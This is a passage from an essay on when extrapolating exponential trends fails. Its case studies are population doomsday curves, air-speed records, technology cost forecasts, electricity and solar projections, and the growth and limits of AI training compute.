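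The limit on birth rates gives a date by which the formula had to fail. Few populations exceed 55 births a year per thousand people, and even at that rate, with no deaths, growth would be only 5.5% a year. The formula required faster growth than that from about 2009. A reader in 1960 could have worked out, without predicting the fall in births, that the curve must fail at least 17 years before it reached infinity.

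Von Foerster and colleagues defended their forecast by saying that it extended only 4% beyond the data, which covered nearly two thousand years. Measured in doublings, it extended much further, because their formula has the population doubling about five times between the year 0 and 1958 and infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

Von Foerster probably did not mean the date as a forecast. Time reported in 1960 that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population steady, and said this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. No one built such a mechanism, but the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

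The data determine the date at which the curve reaches infinity as poorly as they determine a logistic ceiling. Yakovenko recounts that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted world population up to 2000 with infinity set at 2030, 2040 or 2050, and got decent fits with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers try the curve themselves, and suggests that a date near 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

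Yakovenko's proposal replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The curve follows the data closely from 1700 to 2023. But it is nearly symmetrical around its peak, so the forecast of a rapid fall comes from the choice of formula, and there are no data from after a peak to test it. The population appears to have passed 8.23 billion already, within about a year of the paper's publication. Like Yakovenko's curve, an earlier one by the physicist Sergei Kapitza resembles the same hyperbola in the distant past and then slows, but it levels off instead of falling.

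### One S-curve after another

A logistic forecast can also fail when something new replaces what was slowing down. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is any S-shaped curve) cites the air-speed record as an example. Aircraft went through three or four generations of technology, and each improved until it neared its limits and a better one took over.

The first official air speed record, set in 1906, was 41 km/h. By April 1939 a piston-engined Messerschmitt had reached 755 km/h, and gains were getting smaller. An engineer who fitted an S-curve to the speeds of piston aircraft then might have put the ceiling at 800 or 900 km/h. That would have been an excellent forecast for piston aircraft, the fastest of which had reached only 855 km/h by 2017. It would have been far too low for aircraft in general, because a jet raised the record to 976 km/h in 1945 and the SR-71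 Blackbird reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, about four times the predicted ceiling.

A series of S-curves can add up to a lasting exponential under a simple condition. Suppose a new technology arrives every D years, and each follows the same curve as the one before it, except that every value is m times as high. Moving forward D years then multiplies the total f by m:

f(t + D) = m·f(t).

Apart from a repeating wobble, f grows exponentially at the rate ln m/D. If each generation triples the ceiling and a new one arrives every 15 years, the long-run growth rate is about 7% a year, however fast each technology improves when it is new. Projecting such a trend assumes that replacements will keep arriving on time and bringing the same proportional gain.

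The air-speed record met this condition only for a while. It doubled about every eight years up to 1939 and about every seventeen years from then until 1976, when the official record for crewed jet aircraft reached 3,530 km/h. Nobody has beaten it since. If it had continued to double every seventeen years, it would now stand at about 28,000 km/h, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Faster flight was physically possible, since a crewed rocket plane had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967 and an uncrewed jet reached about 10,900 km/h in 2004. Astral Codex Ten attributes the halt partly to a lack of economic reasons to build anything faster, which an economist could perhaps have foreseen, though not from the curve alone.

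Forecasters have often predicted the top of an S-curve too early. Astral Codex Ten's examples include United Nations projections in which falling birth rates level off, a logistic fit to AI time horizons, and a series of official outlooks for solar power. Each year the solar outlooks showed new installations levelling off, and each year installations kept growing. Some of those outlooks were projections from existing policies, which is a partial defence. But anyone who used them as forecasts was wrong in the same direction year after year, which is a good reason to change the curve.

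### How to run the comparison

The comparison should include at least an exponential, a logistic and, if the growth rate has been rising, a hyperbolic curve. If the growth depends on a technology that others could replace, the comparison should also include a curve with a second wave of growth after the first. Each additional constant makes a curve fit the past better, so we can't choose between a curve with two constants and one with five by how closely they fit.

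The person fitting the curves also has to choose a loss function, the rule for scoring how far a curve is from the data, and should report it. Least squares, the usual choice, adds up the squares of the errors. The fit depends heavily on whether these are errors in the quantity itself or in its logarithm. On the original scale, a 10% error in a population of 100 million counts 625 times as much as a 10% error in a population of 4 million, so the latest points almost determine the curve. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally.

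A logistic curve fitted at Texas A&M University to the US censuses from 1790 to 2000 has a ceiling of 443 million, but it starts at 7.8 million people in 1790, when the census counted 3.9 million. This error is barely visible on a chart that runs to 300 million, but it would be clear on a logarithmic chart because the curve starts at twice the counted population. Fitting logarithms usually suits quantities whose errors are proportional to their size, such as old population estimates. It suits very small counts less well, because a day with two cases instead of one would weigh as much as a day with 2,000 instead of 1,000. If fitting the raw values and fitting their logarithms give very different ceilings, the data have not determined the ceiling.

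The next step is to hide the most recent part of the data, fit each curve to the rest, and score its predictions for the hidden part. Hiding points at random is a much easier test, because a curve can pass between known points and still predict badly. Pearl, Reed and Kish's two curves illustrate why the test is necessary. The 1940 curve fitted the sixteen censuses up to that year better, with a typical error of 0.9 million people against 1.4 million for the 1920 curve. But the 1920 curve was closer at every census from 1950 to 2000. Repeating the test from several cut-off dates is also worthwhile, since a single date may fall just before a baby boom.

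Finally, the forecaster should report the range of predictions from all the curves that passed, and the date when they begin to differ by more than the measurement error. In the table with two ceilings, that date is around year 6 if the data are accurate to 5%. A report written in year 4 could therefore reasonably give one figure for year 5, but for year 16 it should give a range of at least 985 to 8,676, extending to 65,536 if the exponential also passed. Reporting only the best-fitting curve would hide this disagreement, even with an error margin, because a margin calculated from one curve is calculated as if that curve were correct.

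## Decide how far ahead to project

In the 1950s the United Nations projected that the world would use 5,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1975 and 19,000 in 2000. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), the 1975 figure was 7% too low and the 2000 figure almost 49% too high. The projection assumed growth of more than 7% a year until 1975, and its two figures imply a slowdown to about 5.5% a year after that, but actual growth after 1975 was nearly two percentage points lower than 5.5%.

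The fifth check is to decide how far ahead a projection is still worth making. A forecaster with records of many similar trends can calculate how fast errors grow. One with a single series can let the growth rate shrink a little each year, and one who knows only how long the trend has lasted can still make a rough guess.

### How fast errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how far off exponential projections of technology costs would have been. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible starting year, they hid the later data, as in the test described earlier, and extended the trend of the previous five yearly changes. This method, called hindcasting, gave more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

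In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. The forecaster takes the average of the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The error has two sources:

- Future shocks add up. Each has variance K², so τ independent shocks have variance K²τ.
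- The estimated trend is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and projecting it for τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m.

The variance of the forecast error is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m).

This is the variance of a logarithm, so a standard deviation of σ means the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of e^σ. If K is 0.2, costs typically end the year about 20% above or below the trend. With the same K and a trend estimated from ten past changes, one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.4 after ten years and 9 after thirty. About a third of outcomes would be further off than that.

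The actual squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts, because shocks in neighboring years tend to go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors well by letting 63% of each shock carry over into the following year. The table gives the factor for one standard deviation both ways, with K = 0.2 and m = 10.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Shocks that carry over |
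|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 8.9 | 19 |

A forecaster can also turn the formula around, by choosing the largest error that would still leave the forecast useful and solving for the horizon. If the forecast has to be right to within a factor F, the horizon is

τ = (m/2)·(√(1 + 4(ln F)²/(mK²)) − 1).

For a factor of two, this gives about seven years with independent shocks. Allowing for the carry-over reduces it to about five.

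The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the record, m. If the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, most of the error comes from misestimating the trend. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they lengthened the record from m = 4 to m = 16. They used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10% a year. They estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

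These error estimates are probably too small for someone choosing a technology today. Farmer and Lafond dropped the technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which ones to drop. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than projected at the longest horizons, although few technologies could be tested that far ahead.

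The main alternative to a plain time trend is Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production rather than on the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) reports that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by about the same amount. A forecaster is therefore unlikely to gain much by switching.

### Letting the growth rate shrink

A damped trend is a compromise between continued growth and no growth. The forecaster multiplies the growth rate r by some number φ between 0 and 1 each year, so that after τ years

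ln x(τ) = ln x(0) + r(φ + φ² + … + φ^τ).

Growth is exponential when φ is 1 and zero when φ is 0. For values in between, the bracket never exceeds φ/(1 − φ), so the projection has a ceiling. Without damping, a quantity growing by 7% a year grows by 97% in ten years. With φ = 0.9, it grows by 49% in ten years and never by more than 84%. With φ = 0.98, it grows by 83% in ten years and eventually reaches about 27 times its starting level. Small differences in φ therefore matter far more over a century than over a decade.

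Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damping on 1,001 business, economic and population series from an earlier forecasting competition. They damped a linear trend, which adds a constant amount each year, rather than an exponential one, and a computer chose φ for each series from its past data. The average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% with an undamped linear trend. Damping made little difference one or two steps ahead, but 18 steps ahead it reduced the average error from 24.8% to 21.7%.

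Most of this gain came from monthly and quarterly series with erratic trends. Gardner and McKenzie looked more closely at a sample of 111 series, in which most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The computer damped only about a fifth of those, and accuracy was about the same as without damping. A competing system that damped every series made some extremely large errors because it fell far behind whenever a strong trend continued. The yearly forecasts went only six years ahead, so the competition is weak evidence about projections over several decades.

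Damping has remained hard to beat in later tests. *Why the damped trend works* (2011) attributes this partly to its flexibility, because fitting φ often reduces it to a simpler method, such as one with no trend. The results support estimating φ from the data rather than assuming a slowdown in every case.

McKenzie and Gardner, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, justify damping with a model in which the trend changes at random. In a simple case, a trend has probability φ of continuing each year, and growth stops for good once it ends. The chance that the trend is still going in year i is φ^i, so the expected growth in the logarithm is exactly the damped sum. Choosing φ therefore amounts to guessing how much longer the trend will last. A φ of 0.9 means nine more years on average, and 0.98 means 49.

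### Trends of unknown cause

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposes Lindy's law as a default for people who have no idea what drives a trend. In its simplest form, the law is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If its age is a, it will last more than t further years only if a is less than a/(a + t) of its whole life, so

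P(more than t further years) = a/(a + t).

Setting this probability to one half gives t = a, so the trend has an even chance of lasting at least as long as it already has. Gott usually quotes a 95% range for the remaining time, which runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age. He applied this to the human species, assuming it was 200,000 years old, and predicted that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

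In May 2026 Alexander applied the rule to progress in AI, which he dates from 2019. After seven years, the trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting more than two further years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. He says that it should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because the expected number of years the trend continues within the next t years is 7·ln(1 + t/7), which grows without limit as t increases.

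This last formula is useful for shorter periods. For a seven-year-old trend, it gives about 6.2 of the next ten years, so someone who thought growth would stop when the trend ended could project about six more years of growth. The starting date also matters. Alexander notes that the trend could also be dated from 2017, which would reduce the chance of it ending within two years to 18%.

Alexander argues more broadly that saying "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" gives no reason to expect a slowdown now. Anyone who predicts one should either explain what drives the trend and when that will run out, or accept the default. That is fair, but people who expect growth to continue for a long time should meet the same standard. The rule that gives a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of ending within two years gives it only a 19% chance of lasting another thirty.

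### Whether we observe trends at a random moment

The physicist Carlton Caves has objected to Gott's derivation for years. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he accepts that if we pick things without regard to their age, half of them will be in the first half of their lives, but he denies that this tells us anything about a particular thing once we know its age.

Caves's example is a list of 24 pet dogs. Six were more than ten years old, and Gott's rule gave each an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. Gott declined, arguing that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the list. By 2008 all six had died.

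Gott tested the rule himself by predicting how much longer each of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993 would stay there. He reports in *Space Longevity* that 94.55% of the predictions succeeded, very close to the expected 95%. But he chose the leaders by date, without regard to how long they had served, which is the one condition under which Caves agrees that the rule must work. The result doesn't show that the rule works for a president who has already served for forty years.

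If we know something's age, we should estimate how much longer it will last from how long similar things usually last. Let S(T) be the share that last longer than T years. Something of age a then has probability S(a + t)/S(a) of lasting more than t further years. This equals a/(a + t) only if S(T) is proportional to 1/T, which means that half of the things that reach any given age also reach twice that age. Dog lifespans clearly don't follow this pattern. We could check whether trends do by collecting past cases and counting how many of those that reached seven years also reached fourteen.

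The rule also implies that a trend becomes less likely to end within the next year as it ages. If the trend has lasted *a* years, that chance is 1/(*a* + 1), or one in eight after seven years and one in 101 after a century. But exponential growth that uses up a limited supply becomes more likely to end as it ages, because each doubling leaves less of the supply. In 1890, for example, the rule would have given even odds that the American population would keep doubling every 25 years for another century, although new land was already running out.

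People also tend to ask about a trend once it has become famous or seems to be faltering, rather than at a random moment. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best bet when we can't identify any relevant time scale, but that we usually can. Alexander largely agrees, saying that the best way to predict a trend is to understand the process behind it. The rule therefore seems most useful as a check on people who claim more certainty than their evidence supports, but it is a poor substitute for estimating when land or customers will run out.

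### Electricity planners who expected growth to continue

For decades before 1973, Americans used about 7% more electricity each year, enough to double consumption every ten years. Then the oil embargo raised energy prices, and in 1974 privately owned utilities generated less electricity than the year before. Many planners treated the drop as an interruption in growth.

*Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a 1994 brief from the US government energy laboratory NREL, lists the ten-year growth rates that American utilities projected each year. The figures come from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body.

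| Year of projection | Projected growth over the next ten years (% a year) |
|---:|---:|
| 1977 | 5.7 |
| 1979 | 4.7 |
| 1981 | 3.4 |
| 1983 | 2.8 |
| 1985 | 2.2 |
| 1989 | 1.9 |
| 1992 | 2.0 |

On a chart, each year's projection starts from the latest data and rises less steeply than the one before, so the projections spread out in what people in the industry call the NERC fan. NREL reports that some groups in the late 1970s projected growth of about 6% a year for the next decade, and that actual growth in the 1980s was about half that. If growth is actually 3% a year, a forecast that assumes 6% will be a third too high after ten years.

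The projections fell every year from 1977 to 1985, and those eight cuts in a row were a warning. A forecaster who expects to lower a forecast next year should lower it now. If a forecast already reflects everything its author knows, the next revision should be about as likely to go up as down, and eight cuts in a row would have a 1 in 256 chance.

Neither statistical method would have prevented the planners' mistake, though Gott's rule would have helped a little. Suppose that growth had varied by about three percentage points from year to year, and that the planners had twenty years of data. The formula for independent shocks then gives a typical error of about 12% after ten years, far less than the actual error, because past fluctuations included nothing like the price rises of the 1970s. If a planner in 1973 had dated the trend from 1945, Gott's rule would have given a 26% chance that it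 would end within ten years, which is enough reason to hesitate before ordering a nuclear power station.

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of the state's public utilities, set out to build five nuclear plants. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power* (1983), Pacific Northwest utilities had expected electricity consumption to keep growing by 7% a year during the 1970s. It grew by 4% instead, and by 1983 the forecast for the rest of the century was 2%. Growth of 7% from 1970 to 2000 would have multiplied consumption by 7.6, while 4% for ten years and 2% for the next twenty would multiply it by 2.2.

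The building program helped cause the slowdown. Delays and overruns raised the estimated cost of the five plants from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells most of the region's hydroelectric power, was paying much of this cost and passed it on to its customers. Its average wholesale price quadrupled between 1979 and 1983, and customers responded by using less electricity. The planners had assumed that demand would grow whatever they did, but building for the projected demand raised prices enough to keep demand below the projection.

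The agency abandoned two of the plants in January 1982. In July 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, which The Christian Science Monitor (1983) called the largest default in US history. It eventually finished only one of the five plants.

Better information was available at the time, but a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, describes the forecasting of the early 1970s as "pretty much straight-line thinking". The forecasting was also circular. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities, which reported them to an industry committee, and the committee added them up and sent the total back to Bonneville. The apparent agreement among dozens of forecasters was partly due to many of the forecasts coming from Bonneville.

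Seattle commissioned an independent study after an environmental group sued the city. *Energy 1990*, published in January 1976, accounted for people using less electricity as the price rose, and estimated how much electricity insulation and other conservation measures could save. That July the city council voted to stay out of the two plants that the agency would later abandon, while 88 other utilities signed contracts to pay for them even if they never produced power.

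Seattle's planners had made the second check, asking what the growth depended on, and found that it depended on price. EPRI's *NERC summary load forecasts*, a review of the industry's projections from 1974 to 1983, gives a similar explanation for the country as a whole. It cites an unexpected economic slowdown, together with either the lasting rise in prices or a failure to predict how strongly customers would react to it.

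Forecasters of total energy use did no better. In *What Can History Teach Us*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared dozens of 1970s forecasts of US energy use in 2000 with actual use, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range. Almost all the forecasts were too high, so the spread between them was a poor guide to the real uncertainty.

NERC later made the opposite mistake. *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that the council was projecting growth of 1.9% a year, substantially below the rate of the previous ten years, and admitted that its past forecasts had been too low.

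### Solar forecasters who expected growth to level off

The International Energy Agency projected in its 2000 *World Energy Outlook* that the world would have 18 gigawatts of solar panels by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The actual total was more than 700 gigawatts.

The agency kept making the same kind of error after solar power had begun to grow quickly. Its main scenario in 2015 kept yearly installations below their 2013 level until at least 2035 (pv magazine, *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*). The 2018 edition projected a decline to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). The world installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020. By 2025 the agency's scenarios averaged 540 to 650 gigawatts a year up to 2035, based on figures in TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. That is at least six times what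 the agency had projected for 2035 seven years earlier.

Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how this happened. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay at about that level. Constant yearly installations mean linear growth in the total, so each new projection implied that exponential growth had just ended. The NERC planners also updated their starting point every year and corrected the trend too slowly, but they overestimated growth.

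The agency defends its scenarios as projections from particular policies, such as those governments have already announced, rather than forecasts. pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) paraphrases this defence with some exasperation. Governments did later adopt stronger policies than the scenarios assumed.

The defence accounts for only part of the error. Installations can grow under unchanged policies when the price of panels is falling by about 10% a year, because at some point people will buy them without a subsidy. This happened in China. Carbon Brief's *Exceptional new normal* (2021) reports that in 2021 the agency raised its estimate of that year's growth in wind and solar to nearly 40% above its figure from a year before. The agency explained that more Chinese projects than expected were going ahead without additional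 subsidies.

Commercial forecasters, who can't use the same defence, also forecast too little solar. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations up to 2024 to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts. The world passed that level in 2020, despite the pandemic. The research firm BloombergNEF forecast in 2019 that 124 to 157 gigawatts would be installed in 2021, and later raised that range to 160 to 209.

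A review of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Total demand changes slowly, so assuming that next year will resemble this year works well, but that assumption fails for something that doubles every few years. The agency would have done better to follow the price of panels and ask when solar power would become cheaper than the alternatives.

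### Lead times and the cost of each error

Before choosing a horizon, a forecaster needs to know how people will use the forecast. *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change* (2024), a presentation by the consultancy Brattle to American energy officials, recommends weighing the probability of forecasting too much or too little demand against the cost of each error.

A standard formula does this. Suppose each unit of capacity that turns out to be missing costs u, and each unit that turns out to be unnecessary costs v. One more unit is worth building as long as the chance of needing it, times u, exceeds the chance of not needing it, times v. The planner should therefore build up to the level that demand has probability

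u/(u + v)

of staying below. If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, this probability is 75%. With the electricity figures used above (K = 0.03 and m = 20), the planner would build about 8% more than the median forecast for ten years ahead, but only about 3% more for two years ahead.

A planner must forecast at least as far ahead as a project takes to build. The utilities that signed contracts in July 1976 were buying plants due in 1982 and 1984, and would be repaying the debt for decades after that. They needed a forecast that held for at least eight years, with no chance to change their plans. NREL points out that solar panels, wind turbines and gas turbines take much less time to build. A utility that chooses them can order a small amount, see how demand develops, and then decide what to order next.

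This advantage has been shrinking. Brattle notes that new generators now wait a long time to connect to the grid and that transmission lines take longer to build, which makes underestimating demand more costly. When such delays hold back growth, the recent trend partly reflects how fast suppliers can build, so a planner who extends it learns little about how much electricity people would buy if they could get it.

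## Apply the checks to AI training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated this total for well-known models. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier.

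OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, partly because companies already owned far more chips for running models than for training them. It added that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". But training runs would reach that spending level in about five years by OpenAI's own figures. The largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, and going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, or 60 months at 3.4 months each. Cheaper hardware would add only about ten months if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years. Carey (2018) warned within two months that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

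### What the trend would have cost by now

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates the cost of continuing the trend. It measures compute in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a computer performing 10^15 operations a second for a full day, which cost about $450 on chips rented from Google. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or $1.65 million if the chips ran at full speed. By the end of 2021, the trend line had reached a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of over $450 million. If the trend had continued, a single training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and as much as annual US GDP in June 2026.

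The June 2026 date follows from the assumptions. If US output grows 3% a year from 2019, it reaches about $26 trillion in 2026, which is 58,000 times $450 million. Growing by that factor takes 15.8 doublings, or 54 months from the end of 2021. The date would move only to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Chips would have run out sooner, since Lohn and Musser estimated that by December 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. If they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, that date would be a year later.

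The trend line would have reached about 1.4 × 10^31 operations by December 2026. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a level the line passed in January 2022. Other models may have used more, but even a training run of 10^27 operations would be 14,000 times smaller than the projection.

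The trend was already failing when GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier, since OpenAI's figures imply about 1,700 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. At the old rate, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much. Lohn and Musser note that GPT-3 fell below their trend line, but they also write that the doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted" to GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

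In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that training compute was still growing about fourfold a year. That is faster than solar installations or mobile phone adoption at their peak, which grew 1.5-fold and twofold a year. Someone who concluded in 2022 that compute was about to level off would therefore also have been badly wrong.

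The fourfold trend has probably slowed as well. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that the best models' training compute was growing more slowly than one might have expected a year earlier. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Fourfold annual growth from its release in March 2023 would give about 3.6 × 10^27 by December 2026, at least 36 times what most of that year's Claude models used.

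### The components of growth

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

C = N·s·u·T,

where N is the number of chips, s the operations each can perform per second, u the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and T the length of the run. AlexNet ran on two chips with a top speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. It trained for about five and a half days at roughly a third of that speed, which makes about 5 × 10^17 operations. Since the numbers multiply, their exponential growth rates add, and the total slows down when any one of them does.

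Chips per run grew the most. AlexNet used two, Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model, used 4,480, and xAI's Grok 3 used more than 100,000, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Using more chips takes more money and a way to divide the work among them. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and at large scale this traffic can delay the whole run. Lohn and Musser thought this was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could divide the work much further. Within three years, xAI was using more than twenty times as many chips as Megatron-Turing had.

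The length of runs has a much lower ceiling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and could reach a full year around 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. A longer run is eventually a waste, because a developer who waits can start with better equipment. Suppose a model must be finished by a fixed date, and the hardware available at the start of a run improves at a continuous rate g. A run of length T then gets compute proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is greatest when

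T = 1/g.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used for training grows about 2.4-fold a year, so g is 0.88 and the best length for a training run is about 14 months. Better algorithms shorten the best length further, because a run that starts later can use them too. Training compute grows 3.4-fold a year when hardware grows 2.4-fold and run duration grows 1.4-fold. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in compute falls to 2.4-fold a year.

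Some of the recent engineering gains in chip speed can't be repeated indefinitely. Lohn and Musser found that Nvidia's leading chip of 2020 performed only 5% more full-precision operations per dollar than its chip of 2017. It trained models faster mainly because it could use less precise numbers. Going from 32 bits per number to 16, then 8, then 4 is only three halvings, and at some point lower precision hurts the model's performance.

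### When clock speed stopped and transistor counts did not

Chipmakers have already been through the end of one exponential. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor. Its power use is proportional to

C·V²·f,

where C here is capacitance (how much charge the transistor holds per volt), V is voltage and f is clock speed, the number of cycles per second. If engineers make its dimensions and voltage 1.4 times smaller, C and V both fall by a factor of 1.4 and the transistor can run 1.4 times faster. Its power use then halves. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip runs faster without getting any hotter.

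This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. At low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays the same, a smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many produces twice the heat. Chipmakers therefore stopped raising clock speeds at the old rate. Intel sold a 3.8 gigahertz processor in 2004, and its fastest in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. If clock speed had continued to double every two years, it would have reached nearly 3,900 gigahertz by 2024.

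Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law describes. Intel's 2004 processor had 125 million, while Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. Whether computing slowed down therefore depended on the program. Programs that must run one step at a time gained little from the extra transistors. Neural network training gained greatly, because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which many processors can do at once. A forecaster in 2004 needed to know which of the two exponentials an application depended on.

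### Four limits on a run in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether power, chip manufacturing, data and latency would allow fourfold yearly growth to continue through 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be technically feasible by then, with power and chips as the main obstacles, according to The Decoder. Such a run would use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Like Murphy's dates for energy use, this finding concerns what is possible, and does not mean anyone will pay for such a run.

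The power limit is easy to reproduce. A run of C operations lasting T seconds needs power

P = C/(εT),

where ε is the number of useful operations per joule of energy. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its usual training precision, and draws about 1,400 watts including its share of servers and cooling. At 40% of top speed, that gives 2.9 × 10^11 operations per joule. A nine-month run of 2 × 10^29 operations would then need 30 gigawatts, roughly the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. Chips four times as efficient would reduce this to about 7 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a similar figure from a separate Epoch AI projection, in which the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and draws 9 gigawatts.

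Latency is the time each step of training has to wait for data to pass through the network and between chips. Each step adjusts the model after it has processed a batch of text, and no step can start before the last one ends. Suppose a run uses 100 trillion tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word) in batches of 60 million. It needs about 1.7 million steps, so a nine-month schedule allows 14 seconds for each. With ten times as many tokens and the same batch size, each step gets 1.4 seconds. Extra chips help only until latency takes up all of that time. Like the limit that ended the growth in clock speed, this one concerns how fast things can happen in sequence.

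By late 2026, physical capacity was still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of 3.3-fold a year, starting with xAI's Colossus and its roughly 100,000 H100s. Ten doublings from Colossus would take until June 2030 and require the equivalent of about 100 million H100s. That many H100s would draw 140 gigawatts, while Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* starts its projections from about 5 gigawatts for all US AI data centers. Even with chips ten times as efficient, this one site would need nearly three times as much power as that US total. The seven-month doubling will therefore almost certainly slow before 2030.

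The leading developers can outgrow the total supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, Epoch AI estimates. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the total 2.5-fold, the time until they use all of it is

t = ln(1/share)/(ln 4 − ln 2.5),

which for a share of 25% is about three years. After that, their growth could be no faster than the growth in total supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes the same point and adds that, with the industry already investing close to $1 trillion a year, speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes.

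AI has also benefited from factories that already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT came out in 2022, manufacturers were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. They could quickly switch that capacity to AI. Once AI chips take up most of the advanced production lines, making more of them will require new factories, which take years to build.

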